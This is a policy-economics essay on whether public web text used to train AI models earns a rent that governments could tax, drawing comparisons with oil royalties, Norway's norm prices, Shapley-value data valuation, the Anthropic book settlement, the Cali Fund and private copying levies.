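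An American reader might reply that France could fund its own dividend by charging the company 5% of its sales in France. It could not sensibly charge for its citizens' data on worldwide revenue, because if twenty countries each claimed 5% on the same grounds, the company would owe all its revenue. On French sales of $2 billion, the charge would raise $100 million, or about $1.45 for each resident. The novelist would receive something, but the amount would depend on how much AI the French buy, not on what they have written. If Senegal, where many authors also write in French, bought $10 million of the same company's services, a 5% charge there would raise less than 3 cents a person.

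## Whether public data earns a rent

Even an undisputed owner can collect a rent only if the resource earns one. An oil field earns a rent because oil is scarce, burning it uses it up, and the law lets the owner keep other people out. A web page that anyone can copy has none of these properties. Data that a company can lock away, and pages that people have yet to write, are closer to oil.

### Scarcity

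The field in the earlier example earned $50 a barrel because nobody else could pump that oil, but every AI developer can draw on the same web. Much of it is in Common Crawl's free archive. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) note in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* that filtered versions of the archive supplied over 80% of the training text for OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's Llama.

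Two hypothetical developers each spend $1 billion on chips and staff to build similar models. Without the web, each would also have had to pay writers $10 billion for the same text. Neither can add that $10 billion to its prices, because the other also got the text for free and would undercut it. Competition pushes both towards a price that covers the $1 billion and a normal return, so the saving goes to customers.

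Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, argues that training material accounts for most of a model's value because paying for it would cost more than everything else that goes into the model. But the cost of replacing something is different from the price it can command. For example, breathable air would cost even more to replace, but nobody earns a rent on it.

### Data that its holder can withhold

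Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, ask who should own data that its holder can keep from others. In their model, each firm sells its own version of a product, such as a self-driving car, and every sale generates data that can improve the product. A firm's output is D<sup>η</sup> × L, where D is the data it uses, L is its labour, and η measures how much data matters. With η at their central value of 0.06, doubling the data raises output per worker by about 4%. The same data could also improve every rival's cars at no further cost.

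If firms own the data, they use all of their own, which is more than their customers would like for privacy reasons. They sell only 13% of it to other firms, because a better-informed rival might drive them out of business. If consumers own the data, they sell 49% of it to every firm that wants it. This is a little below the 56% that would be best for society, because firms with market power pay less for data than it is worth.

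Jones and Tonetti estimate that people would be about 93% as well off as possible if firms owned the data, over 99% if consumers owned it, and 40% if the government banned data sales. With ten firms that each generate 100 units of data, a firm would have 217 units to learn from under firm ownership and 490 under consumer ownership.

These percentages are illustrative, and η is based on what Jones and Tonetti call a casual guess that data accounts for at most 5% of national output. In their model, firm ownership does slightly better when rivals pose little threat and people care strongly about privacy. According to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Is data nonrivalrous*, the conclusions depend on how the model defines data and rivalry.

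The gains in the model come from giving data to firms that would otherwise lack it, so the model does not support public ownership of the web. Every developer already has the open web, so a new owner who charged for it could only reduce its use. The argument for consumer ownership is much stronger for driving records, shopping histories and conversations with chatbots, which companies now keep to themselves.

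Data of this kind increasingly separates one developer from another. Williams observes that AI companies reuse the same public datasets while spending more and more on private ones. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Times* and *Le Monde*, among others, admitted OpenAI's crawlers but blocked its competitors', and they attribute this to licensing deals. Reddit has a data-sharing agreement with Google. An archive that only one developer may use can earn a rent, but the publisher or platform will bargain for that rent. Neither the people who wrote the Reddit posts nor the public are party to Reddit's agreement with Google.

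### Hotelling's rule

The economist Harold Hotelling worked out in 1931 how the price of an exhaustible resource should change over time. An owner can sell a barrel today and invest the money, or leave the barrel in the ground and sell it later. Owners will do some of both only if the two choices pay equally well, so the price minus the cost of extraction has to rise at the rate of interest:

p<sub>t</sub> − c = (p<sub>0</sub> − c)(1 + r)<sup>t</sup>

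Here p<sub>0</sub> is the price today, p<sub>t</sub> the price after t years, c the cost of extracting a barrel, and r the yearly interest rate. With a price of $80, a cost of $30 and interest at 5%, the owner clears $50 a barrel by selling today, and must expect to clear $52.50 next year for waiting to be as profitable. After ten years the margin should be about $81 and the price about $111. If owners expected a margin of only $51 next year, they would pump more now, and today's price would fall until waiting was as profitable as selling. Actual oil prices have been far less steady, because new discoveries and better drilling keep changing both the stock and the cost.

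On this account, the $50 exists because a barrel sold today cannot be sold later. Copying a file does not prevent anyone from selling it later, so its margin starts at zero and, under the rule, stays at zero.

A publisher that can charge for its archive has no reason to hold it back either. It can license the same articles this year and again next year, so waiting would only lose it a year's income. Many articles also lose value with age, such as instructions for a program that nobody uses any more, whereas oil left in the ground gains value in Hotelling's model.

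Serving the copies does cost money. Wikimedia reports that bots account for 35% of its page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic. Human readers mostly want popular articles, which Wikimedia stores on servers near them, while crawlers also request obscure pages that must come from its main data centre. Wikimedia could reasonably charge the crawlers' owners for this expense, but the fee would not be a rent because it would only repay a cost.

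### New questions and new readers

Chan and colleagues predicted in early 2023 that chatbots would reduce the supply of new writing, and researchers have since looked for that effect in two of the largest public sources.

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer one another's questions. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compared its weekly posts with those on four sites for which ChatGPT was a weaker substitute: its Russian and Chinese counterparts and two mathematics sites. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, posting on Stack Overflow fell by 15.6% relative to the other four.

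The fall has since become much larger. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, studied 2.3 million questions about 30 programming languages. They found that by November 2025 programmers were asking about 80% fewer questions than they would have if the trend from the two years before ChatGPT had continued. This estimate has no comparison site, so it also includes the effect of anything else that drove programmers away in those three years.

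Han and colleagues then had a language model grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions about Python. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total to 6.7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%. They conclude that difficult questions have become more common, but this is true only of their share. If Python questions fell by the average 80%, there are now 20 for every 100 on the old trend. About 11 of those are advanced, down from 15, and about one is basic, down from 33.

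Some of this loss matters little, because the old answers are still online and beginners had already asked how to write a loop many times. But each new programming tool needs a new set of simple answers, and questions fell most steeply for the most popular languages. Some questions have moved to chatbots. When a programmer asks a chatbot, the question, the suggested fix and the complaint that it didn't work stay in one company's records, whereas Stack Overflow would have published them. Where the company can train on these records, part of the commons has become private data, which can earn a rent.

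The evidence from Wikipedia is more mixed. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, study AI Overviews, the summaries that Google began showing above its search results to all American users in May 2024. Because Google did not yet show them by default in Germany or France, they compared visits from search engines to about 500,000 English articles with visits to the same articles in German, and did the same with French. In the latest version, from October 2026, English visits fell by 5.45% relative to German and 4.82% relative to French, or about 100 million visits a month.

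Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If American readers account for the whole effect, their visits from search fell by 12% to 14%. Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* that Google disputes the measure of referrals.

Wikipedia's total readership has fallen further. The Signpost (2026), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's editors, cites data from the traffic firm Similarweb showing 23% fewer visits in 2025 than in 2022. The article's author doubts that AI summaries are the main reason and sees a generational change.

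Wikipedia's editors began to leave long before chatbots arrived, although fewer readers could also mean fewer editors. Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System*, found that edits to English articles peaked around 2007 and had fallen by 55% by 2025. They also tested whether ChatGPT changed work on the pages where editors discuss articles and set policy. Edits to the policy pages dropped by 22% to 25% relative to article edits when ChatGPT came out, but the long-term trend did not change. Because the test measures changes relative to article edits, it would miss a decline that affected articles and policy pages equally.

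### Sites that block crawlers

People can also keep writing but stop sharing. A website can ask crawlers to stay away by naming them in a file called robots.txt. Crawlers can ignore the request, although Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite 2025 research in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl complied.

In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) checked 14,000 web domains behind three popular training datasets, including C4, which dates from 2019. In the year to April 2024, sites holding about 5% of C4's text closed themselves completely to at least one major AI-related crawler. For text from its largest and best-maintained sources, the share was 28%. A site counts as closed even if it shut out only OpenAI, so the share closed to any one developer was smaller.

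By September 2025, according to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 10.6% of the million most-visited websites blocked OpenAI's training crawler, as did 25% of the top thousand. Among news outlets, 55% of those rated high for factual reporting blocked it, compared with under 4% of those rated low. This may reduce the share of text from highly rated news outlets in training data. In FineWeb, a large dataset made from Common Crawl, that share fell from 0.46% in the 2020 release to 0.26% in the 2025 release. But the share of FineWeb that a model graded as educational rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since.

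Search engines copied publishers' pages but sent readers back, and publishers have reason to feel that this bargain has broken down with AI. Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* reports that in July 2025 Anthropic's crawlers fetched 38,000 pages for every visitor the company sent to a website, down from 286,000 in January. Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for nearly a fifth of the internet, began blocking AI crawlers by default that month. *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up* describes newer controls that block training crawlers but admit search engines, and a tool for charging selected automated visitors.

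Blocking AI crawlers can reduce a site's traffic. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, found that about three-quarters of leading publishers blocked them from mid-2023 onwards. In the six weeks after a large publisher blocked them, its weekly visits fell by about 7% relative to publishers that had not. Browsing data from American households show a similar but less precisely estimated fall, so the lost visits were probably not all from bots. Zhao and Berman suggest that people forget a newspaper that chatbots no longer mention. Some publishers unblocked the crawlers in 2024. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) summarises another study, which found that blocking grew more slowly after its first surge and that a few sites had begun to invite AI crawlers.

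If enough sites stay closed to crawlers, new writing will become scarce and its publishers will be able to earn a rent on it. Pages already collected would remain available. More than 20% of the text collected before 2024 for FineWeb's educational subset came from sites that now block Common Crawl, yet anyone can still download the dataset. Paying people to keep contributing could justify a charge even if existing pages earn no rent.

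### Where the profit goes

Profits give a rough idea of which parts of the AI industry are scarce. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that train and run AI models, reported a net profit of $120 billion on sales of $216 billion for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. SK Hynix, a South Korean maker of memory for those chips, reported an operating profit of 47 trillion won on sales of 97 trillion won for 2025. Customers wanted more chips and memory than factories could supply.

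Amazon's cloud business had an operating profit of about $46 billion on sales of $129 billion in 2025, although much of that came from services that have little to do with AI. The largest cloud companies are spending roughly $700 billion on data centres this year. A normal return of 10% would be $70 billion a year on top of recovering that spending, so even a very large profit could contain little rent.

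Model developers have done worse. Press reports put OpenAI's operating loss in the first half of 2025 at $7.8 billion, on revenue of $4.3 billion. Losses like this mean that the companies that copied the web were not making the most money from AI. They could still earn a rent later, because their sales have been growing quickly and a company that stopped building larger models could show a profit much sooner.

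Competition from open models also limits what developers can charge. The best open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. A company that pays $40 per million tokens for a leading closed model could instead run an open model on rented computers and pay only for the computing. It will pay the higher price for work where a few months' lead matters, or for convenience and support. The extra income from the lead is a quasi-rent, which lasts only as long as the developer keeps spending to stay ahead.

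Both kinds of model learned from much the same public text, which helps explain why both are useful but not why customers pay more for one of them. When a customer switches to the free model, the money for computing still goes to cloud companies and chip makers.

### Scale, computing power and lock-in

Developers may still earn large rents for other reasons. Training is expensive, while serving one more customer is comparatively cheap. If a model costs $5 billion to train, a company with 500 million users must recover $10 from each, and a rival with 50 million must recover $100. This could leave room for only a few companies, which could then keep their prices above cost. Access to scarce chips has a similar effect. Customers may also find it hard to leave once a chatbot holds years of their conversations, or once a business has built its software around one model.

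Rents of this kind are a good reason to tax rent or make competition policy stricter. They would exist even if the developers had bought all their training data, so their existence is not evidence that the public's writing created them.

A supporter of royalties can fairly reply that the web is necessary, since chips would earn nothing without data to train on. When one input is free and another is scarce, the owner of the scarce one can collect part of what the free one contributes. If anyone may fish in a bay but only three companies own boats, the companies' profits will include some of the value of the fish. Free text probably raises the demand for Nvidia's chips in the same way. How to divide the profit between text and computing power is a question of valuation.

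Whoever controlled the bay could charge boats for entry and take some of that profit, because the owners would rather pay than stay in port. The public cannot do this with pages that developers have already copied. It would have to use a tax, and it would matter a great deal which companies paid. A royalty on model developers would fall on companies that may be making losses, and Nvidia would owe nothing directly. A rent tax on all companies would collect from Nvidia now, and from the developers if they begin to earn rents.

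## How the public share could be valued

To claim a share of AI profits for the use of public data, a government has to estimate how much of the profit came from that data. Oil states have an easier task because oil has a published daily world price, but companies still find ways to report a lower one.

### Oil sold within one company

Oil companies often sell crude to their own refineries. Economists call the price of a sale between two parts of the same group a transfer price. *Gullfaks reference price*, Kvadsheim's article for the Norwegian Petroleum Museum, describes the temptation to set this price low. A low price moves profit from production, which Norway taxes heavily, to refining, which it taxes like any other business.

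According to Norsk Petroleum's *The petroleum tax system*, oil companies in Norway pay the ordinary 22% company tax and a special tax of 71.8%. They deduct the ordinary tax before calculating the special tax, so the combined rate is 78%. Suppose the example field is Norwegian, sells its million barrels at $80 each and has deductible costs of $30 a barrel. On the $50 million profit, the ordinary tax takes $11 million and the special tax takes $28 million of the remaining $39 million. If the company instead sells the oil to its own refinery for $70 a barrel, $10 million of profit moves to the refinery, where it is taxed at only 22%, and total tax falls by $5.6 million. If it sells at that price to its own trading subsidiary in a country with no profits tax, it could save $7.8 million.

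Norway taxes oil companies on a "norm price" instead of their actual sale price. A Petroleum Price Board sets the norm price by estimating what independent buyers would have paid. A company that sells to its own refinery for $70 when the norm price is $80 still pays tax on $80. If it sells for $82, it keeps the extra $2 tax-free, which gives it a reason to sell for as much as it can.

The board needed a lot of information to set oil prices for the first quarter of 2026. Dated Brent, the benchmark for North Sea oil, rose from $62.35 a barrel on January 1 to $134.20 on March 31. The board therefore set a price for each day in *Norm Price for Crude Oil Produced on the Norwegian Continental Shelf* (2026), a letter to the companies. It adjusted a five-day average of Brent for the quality of each field's oil, subtracting up to $4.45 a barrel or adding up to $2.85. It used the companies' own sales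 reports, price agencies and a consultancy, and revised some preliminary figures when better information arrived. Companies had 30 days to appeal. According to the Norwegian Ministry of Energy's *Petroleum Price Board and the norm prices*, officials use the actual sale price for natural gas and for crudes without a norm price.

The United States was slower to stop relying on company prices. In 1996 two whistle-blowers sued 18 large oil companies, alleging that the companies paid federal royalties on a "posted" price at the well instead of the market price, as Petroleum News' *Oil companies reach tentative $185 million settlement in underpaid royalty lawsuit* (1999) reports. By January 2001 the government had settled such claims for more than $392 million, according to the Justice Department's *Shell Oil to Pay United States $110 Million* (2001). Officials had meanwhile changed the rule so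 that most oil a company did not sell to an independent buyer would be valued at the open-market price. They expected this to bring in another $67.3 million a year. The rule took more than four years and five drafts, according to the Minerals Management Service's *MMS Publishes Final Rule for Valuing Oil From Federal Lands* (2000).

Large oil, gas and mining groups still shift some of their profit to tax havens. In *The Global Allocation of Extractive Windfalls*, Chiocchetti and Moreau-Kastler (2025) used the groups' country-by-country reports to trace the extra profit from rising commodity prices. The groups booked about 20 cents of each additional dollar in havens. The haven subsidiaries did not sell more to outsiders when prices rose, which suggests that the profit reached them through sales inside the group. Chiocchetti and Moreau-Kastler estimate that the groups shifted $26.5 billion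 a year on average.

The IMF study *Is There Money on the Table?* (Beer and Devlin, 2021) found that a tax rate one percentage point higher was associated with slightly over 3% less reported profit in the extractive industries. It found only weak evidence that ordinary transfer-pricing rules reduce profit shifting, but found that limits on interest deductions do. One remedy it suggests is for officials to set the prices used for tax, as Norway does.

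Officials setting a norm price for web pages would have no benchmark like Brent crude. Norwegian crude sells within a few dollars a barrel of Brent, while two archives of the same length may differ in value a thousandfold, and companies rarely publish what they pay for them. Shares in an unlisted AI company are easier to value, because officials can at least look up the price in its last funding round.

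### The cost of writing the data again

One substitute for a price is replacement cost, the amount a developer would have to spend to produce an equivalent dataset from scratch. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates this cost for the training data of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024.

They deliberately kept their estimate low. They calculated the cost of paying people to write as many words as each dataset contains, at 30 words a minute, which leaves almost no time to think, and $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. That is about a fifth of a cent per word, or $150 for a 70,000-word novel. They compared the result with the cost of training the model, including chips, electricity and, for some models, staff.

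The estimated cost of the data exceeded the cost of training for every model. Kandpal and Raffel summarise the gap as 10 to 1,000 times, but they put it at 300 times for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 6,000 times for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. The ratio also rises when a developer trains more cheaply, even though the text is no more valuable. Kandpal and Raffel also compared the cost of ten companies' data with each company's annual revenue. The data cost exceeded a tenth of revenue for eight of the companies, and all of it for three.

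The result depends heavily on the assumed wage and writing speed. By the same method, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560 to write, but its publisher spent $32 million on the 15th edition before printing, or 80 cents a word. A dataset of 10 trillion words would cost about $21 billion at Kandpal and Raffel's rate and $8 trillion at the *Britannica*'s rate.

The estimate could also be far too high. At its list price, GPT-6 Luna would write 10 trillion words for about $7 million. That text would be a poor replacement, and the model can write it only because people wrote the originals, but a developer would still consider this cheap alternative when deciding what to pay for the next dataset. Kandpal and Raffel also cite research in which a model trained on the same text four times lost little quality. A developer facing a $21 billion bill might therefore buy a quarter of the words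 and repeat them, cutting the bill to about $5 billion.

Replacement cost is therefore better evidence of how much work the public did than of what that work would sell for. Kandpal and Raffel use it to measure the work, since their argument is about what companies owe the people who wrote the text. They suggest that companies pay a share of revenue rather than the full sum in advance, partly because only the richest could afford to pay it all at once.

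### The prices buyers have paid

Some developers pay for text through licensing agreements, including with *The Atlantic*, the publisher Wiley and Reddit. Press reports in 2024 put Google's payment to Reddit at about $60 million a year. They also described a HarperCollins offer for some of its non-fiction books at $5,000 a title for three years, split between the author and the publisher.

The largest payment so far is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers, which a federal judge gave final approval in July 2026. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) gives the number of eligible books as 482,460, or about $3,109 each. Owners claimed 440,490 of them. The court cut the lawyers' fees to about $101.56 million, according to the Authors Guild. That leaves about $3,175 for each claimed book, before other expenses are deducted.

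The table applies several prices to a 70,000-word novel and then to 10 trillion words of text.

| Basis of the price | One novel | 10 trillion words |
|---|---|---|
| One printed copy | $20 | $2.9 billion |
| Typing at the median minimum wage | $150 | $21 billion |
| Anthropic settlement | $3,109 | $444 billion |
| HarperCollins offer, for three years | $5,000 | $714 billion |
| Cost per word of the *Britannica* | $56,000 | $8 trillion |

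The settlement is a poor guide to the price of training data because it was compensation for piracy. According to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), Judge Alsup had objected only to the millions of books that Anthropic took from pirate websites, and the company paid to avoid a trial over damages for those. Fixed damages usually start at $750 a work and can reach $150,000 if the copying was wilful, which gives a range of $362 million to $72 billion for 482,460 works.

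The settlement also covered a small selection of works. At 70,000 words each, the eligible books come to about 34 billion words, or about 0.3% of the 10 trillion. Owners of the other pirated books received nothing from it.

Licence fees come closer to a real price for data, but buyers choose what to license. They pay for archives that are unusually good or that the owner can restrict access to, and the fee may also cover fresh articles every day, permission to quote them and protection from a lawsuit. A forum post from 2012 offers none of these things. Owners also could not all charge the same price at once. A developer that pays $5,000 for one useful book would drop most of the text long before the bill for everything reached $714 billion.

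### What the data adds to a model

Data valuation estimates a dataset's contribution directly, from how much worse a model would be without it. In the simplest method, the leave-one-out test, a developer trains the model on all the data, trains it again without one dataset, and treats the difference in performance or earnings as that dataset's value.

The difference a single author makes is close to zero, as Chan and colleagues noted. Adding up millions of such values would also give a total near zero, although there would be no model if none of these authors had contributed.

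The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, avoids this. Imagine adding the inputs one at a time and recording how much earnings rise when each one arrives. An input's value is its average rise over every possible order:

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φ<sub>i</sub> is the value of input i, n is the number of inputs, and v(S) is what the model earns with only the inputs in the group S. The sum covers every group without i, and the fraction is the share of all possible orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The values sum to the total earnings, and two inputs that add the same amount to every group they could join have equal values.

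Suppose a developer has two identical datasets, and either one is enough to earn $100 million. A leave-one-out test values each at zero, because removing one leaves earnings unchanged. Shapley's rule averages what each dataset adds across the possible orders of adding them. The first dataset adds $100 million and the second adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each is worth $50 million.

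Now suppose the developer needs both its one dataset and its one cluster of chips to earn the $100 million. Removing either loses everything, so a leave-one-out test values each at $100 million, and the two values add up to twice what the developer earned. In Shapley's calculation, the first input to arrive adds nothing and the second adds the full $100 million. Averaging over the two possible orders again gives each input a value of $50 million.

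The even split between data and computing power comes from counting them as two inputs, and a different count changes the shares even if the model stays the same. If the developer's engineers are a third essential input, each input gets $33.3 million and the data's share falls to a third. If the data instead counts as two essential inputs, such as code and prose, alongside the chips, its share rises to two-thirds. A variant called the Owen value fixes the groups in advance, dividing the money between data and chips before dividing it within each, but someone still has to choose the groups.

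| Inputs, all essential | Leave-one-out value of all data | Shapley value of all data |
|---|---|---|
| Data and chips | $100 million | $50 million |
| Data, chips and engineers | $100 million | $33.3 million |
| Code, prose and chips | $100 million | $66.7 million |

Producing oil also requires both the oil and a drilling rig, but Norway separates their contributions without calculating a Shapley value. Rigs have a market price, so the tax office subtracts their cost and treats the remainder as profit from the field. Officials could do the same for AI by subtracting the cost of chips and staff, and a normal return on investment, from a developer's revenue. The remainder would include the value of a few months' technical lead and of customers who find it hard to switch, so officials could not credit it all to data. A developer that is losing money would have no remainder.

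### Tests on large models

Even a perfect rule would take a lot of computation to apply. A leave-one-out test of ten datasets takes eleven training runs. The full Shapley calculation takes about a thousand, one for every combination of datasets, and for twenty datasets it takes about a million. Neither method can value a single page. Two training runs on identical data differ a little because the parameters start from random numbers, and one blog post would usually make less difference than that.

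Researchers therefore use shortcuts known as training-data attribution methods. Some calculate how the model's parameters would shift if one page counted slightly less in training. Others compare saved snapshots of the model from before and after it was trained on the page. Most of these methods score a page by how much less likely a particular answer would have been without it. Kandpal and Raffel judged in 2025 that many of them were still impractical for large language models.

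Comparing a model's output with its training text takes less computation. In April 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, released OLMoTrace, which searches trillions of tokens of training text within seconds for passages that match a model's answer word for word. The matches can show where a phrase may have come from. But the same sentence may appear on many pages, and a model may have learned about a subject from pages it never repeats. Kandpal and Raffel doubt that methods based on similarity are accurate enough to decide who gets paid.

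A better attribution score would still have to be converted into money. If a lawyer pays for an AI-written memo, the training pages that made its wording likely may not be the ones that made it worth buying. A method that attributes wording perfectly could therefore send most of the fee to people who wrote standard legal phrases.

### A presumed share and equal payments

Vincent's proposed tax on rent from the commons assumes that half of an AI company's rent comes from public data, which avoids having to measure contributions. On his blog, Data Leverage, he writes that "we just need to pick some number" and notes that 50% happens to appear in Sanders's plan. Shapley's rule would give the same figure if public data and everything else were treated as two inputs, both essential. Other rules give different figures, which change the tax owed. The table uses Vincent's example of $10 billion in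 rent and the 30% tax rate from earlier.

| Rule for the data's share | Share | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive price of text that anyone can copy | 0% | $0 |
| Shapley value, with three inputs | 33.3% | $1 billion |
| Shapley value, with two inputs | 50% | $1.5 billion |
| Leave-one-out test on all public data | 100% | $3 billion |

Vincent would accept experiments as grounds for a lower tax, but companies could choose the experiments that favor them. Suppose a company trains a model on a public encyclopedia and a licensed one that cover the same facts. It removes the public one, finds that the model is no worse, and reports that the public data contributed nothing. An auditor could remove the licensed one instead and conclude, with equally good evidence, that the licensed data contributed nothing. The law would have to say which test counts, or require both and average the results.

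The same difficulty affects payments to individuals. Kandpal and Raffel think it might be reasonable to pay more for more useful text, but most web pages carry no machine-readable record of who wrote them, and a name alone is not enough to send someone money. Even with such a record, the restaurant reviewer in the earlier example would be due only 50 cents of the $1 billion. In the Anthropic settlement, which covered published books with known owners, the lawyers alone cost about $230 per book claimed.

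Dividing the $1 billion equally would be cheaper to administer and would give each American about $3. But it would ignore differences in what people are due, such as the novelist's $100 in that example. Vincent accepts this for past data, where he recommends collecting and paying out money without fine distinctions. He thinks finer pricing could make sense in some future markets, where buyers and sellers agree on terms in advance.

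Tax law offers some support for this approach, because it often uses a fixed convention when the true figure cannot be determined. For its ordinary company tax, Norway lets oil companies deduct the cost of a platform in equal parts over six years, however long the platform lasts. It used to apply a rougher convention to interest, because nobody can trace which loan paid for which platform. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Petroleum Taxation Act* (1975), as it stood in 2013, let a company deduct from its offshore income a proportion of its interest equal to 50% of the ratio of its offshore assets to its debt. A company with $6 billion of offshore assets and $5 billion of debt could deduct 60% of its interest this way and the rest from its income on land. Lawmakers chose the 50%, but companies could plan for it and officials could check the deduction from the accounts. Beer and Devlin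 recommend more formulas of this kind for oil and mining, where case-by-case judgements have worked badly.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because oil conventions are usually tied to actual prices or costs. The price board can compare its norm prices with real sales. Six-year depreciation may get the timing wrong, but the deductions still add up to what the company spent. No later sale or set of accounts would show whether the true contribution of public data was 10% or 90%.

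A fixed public share would also matter less than it seems to, because taxing half of a company's rent at 30% raises as much as taxing all of it at 15%. Lawmakers who allowed no reductions for licensed data could drop the 50% share and debate only the 15% rate, as Norway does with its 78% petroleum tax. The share affects the amount collected only if companies can reduce it with evidence, and then the choice between a leave-one-out test and a Shapley value could be worth billions of dollars to them.

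## What existing charges on shared information have collected

Some governments already charge for shared information without calculating what any one contribution was worth. The parties to the UN's biodiversity treaty ask companies that use public genetic data to pay into a common fund. Many countries, most of them in Europe, put a levy on phones and blank discs because people copy music and films onto them. India has proposed a compulsory licence for AI training.

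### The Cali Fund

A company that wants to collect a plant in another country usually needs that country's consent and may have to share what it earns. But once a researcher has published the plant's DNA sequence in an online database, a company can download it for free. Negotiators call such data digital sequence information. In 2024 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity created the Cali Fund to close this gap.

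Under the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024), companies that benefit directly or indirectly from the data "should" contribute 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue. The request applies to companies that exceed two of three thresholds, averaged over three years: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. The listed sectors include pharmaceuticals, cosmetics, plant breeding, and AI services related to genetic data. Public databases, universities and public research institutes are exempt, as are companies in those sectors that don't use the data. A company that pays receives a certificate exempting it from further requests that year.

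The rate applies to the whole company, so nobody has to work out how much the sequences earned. The decision doesn't specify which of the two rates a company should choose. *From global biodiversity commitments to local action* (Makowska-Curran, 2026) assumes that each company pays the smaller sum. For the drug maker AstraZeneca, 0.1% of revenue was about $54 million in 2024 and 1% of profit was about $87 million, so it would pay on revenue. A company with a profit margin below 10% would pay on profit, and one that made a loss, as some AI developers do, would pay nothing.

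The Cali Fund opened in February 2025. The first payment it received was $1,000, according to Carbon Brief's *Cali Fund aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation*. By October 2026 it had received $7,085 from three companies, and two others had pledged $3,571, according to EconoTimes' *Cali Fund Collects Just US$7,085 From Three Companies Since Launch*. If the three paid 0.1% of revenue, their combined sales were about $7 million, far below the $50 million threshold, so they were probably too small to be expected to pay.

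Makowska-Curran used the accounts of 21,690 eligible companies in 100 countries to estimate how much the fund could collect. She estimated $3.6 billion a year if all of them paid and $929 million with realistic voluntary uptake, though she expected a slow start. The sector that includes AI would contribute about $900 million of the larger sum and about $100 million of the smaller one. Neither figure includes American companies, because the United States has not joined the convention.

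*Revealed* (Dwyer, 2025) used emails between the British government and drug companies to show why the money did not arrive. Earlier negotiating texts had used "will" and "shall", but the final one used "should". Officials invited AstraZeneca to be a "frontrunner", and it declined a meeting while it worked out its position. GSK, another drug maker, thought a revenue-based payment was disproportionate and preferred a subscription for access to the databases. The industry's British trade association urged the government to discourage national laws on the subject.

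A campaigner told Agence France-Presse that no country has a law encouraging companies to contribute, EconoTimes reports. Companies want governments to recognise the certificates so that they don't have to pay twice for the same data. A company gains little from a certificate if it faces no penalty for not having one.

A compulsory charge would have raised more. ICF, a consultancy, estimated for the British government in 2024 that a 1% levy on the profits of large British companies that depend on the data would bring in nearly £64 million a year. It expected the levy to do some harm to innovation, but less than a flat fee or a subscription would.

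### The 2026 meeting in Yerevan

The 2024 rules called for the parties to set the thresholds, the rates and a formula for sharing the money at their next meeting, in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. The meeting president's draft decision, also called *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, put off all three until later meetings. It reaffirmed 1% and 0.1% as indicative rates and set up a working group to report to the 2028 meeting. It also asked governments for their views on what "direct and indirect use" of the data means, which the parties had left undefined. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that countries approved all the major texts, so the final decision is probably close to the draft.

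Under the draft, the fund's steering committee could start paying out before 2028 only if the fund reached $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had received. According to the Cali Fund's *MPTF Office Generic Annual Narrative Report* (2026), the permanent secretariat did not start work in 2025 for lack of resources, and the convention lent some of its employees instead.

### Levies on phones and blank media

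Many countries let people copy music, films and books for private use without asking the owner. A 2001 European Union directive requires member states that allow this to ensure owners receive fair compensation, and most of these states fund it through a levy on devices and discs used for copying. The manufacturer or importer pays the levy and usually adds it to the price. In France, the levy on a new phone with more than 64 gigabytes of storage is €14 before sales tax, whatever the buyer does with it.

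These levies raised €1.06 billion worldwide in 2024, according to *New private copying global study highlights continued importance* by CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies. CISAC describes the revenue as broadly stable for nearly two decades, so it has lost value after inflation. The table also includes figures from the French culture ministry, CISAC's reports on audiovisual authors and on Finland, and the *Annual Report 2025* of GEMA, the German society for composers, songwriters and music publishers. GEMA receives only part of the German levy.

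| Recipients | Amount | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All rights holders, worldwide | €1.06 billion in 2024 | Broadly stable |
| All rights holders, France | About €250 million a year | Down from nearly €300 million about ten years ago |
| Audiovisual authors, worldwide | €79.6 million in 2024 | Down 10.3% in a year |
| GEMA, Germany | €50.6 million in 2025 | Down 11% in a year |
| Rights holders, Finland | €5.5 million a year | Halved in 2024 |

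Much of the difference from the Cali Fund comes from the levy being compulsory. Every company that sells phones in France owes it on each one, so none loses customers to competitors by paying. Companies that could contribute to the Cali Fund fear that loss. The levy is also easier to collect, because each customer bears only a few euros and the societies that collect it already had decades of experience with royalties.

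A compulsory scheme does not guarantee a steady income if the money passes through the state. Finland replaced its levy with a payment from the government's budget, then halved the payment. A government that paid for new writing on the web out of general taxation could cut that funding too.

### Counting phones instead of copies

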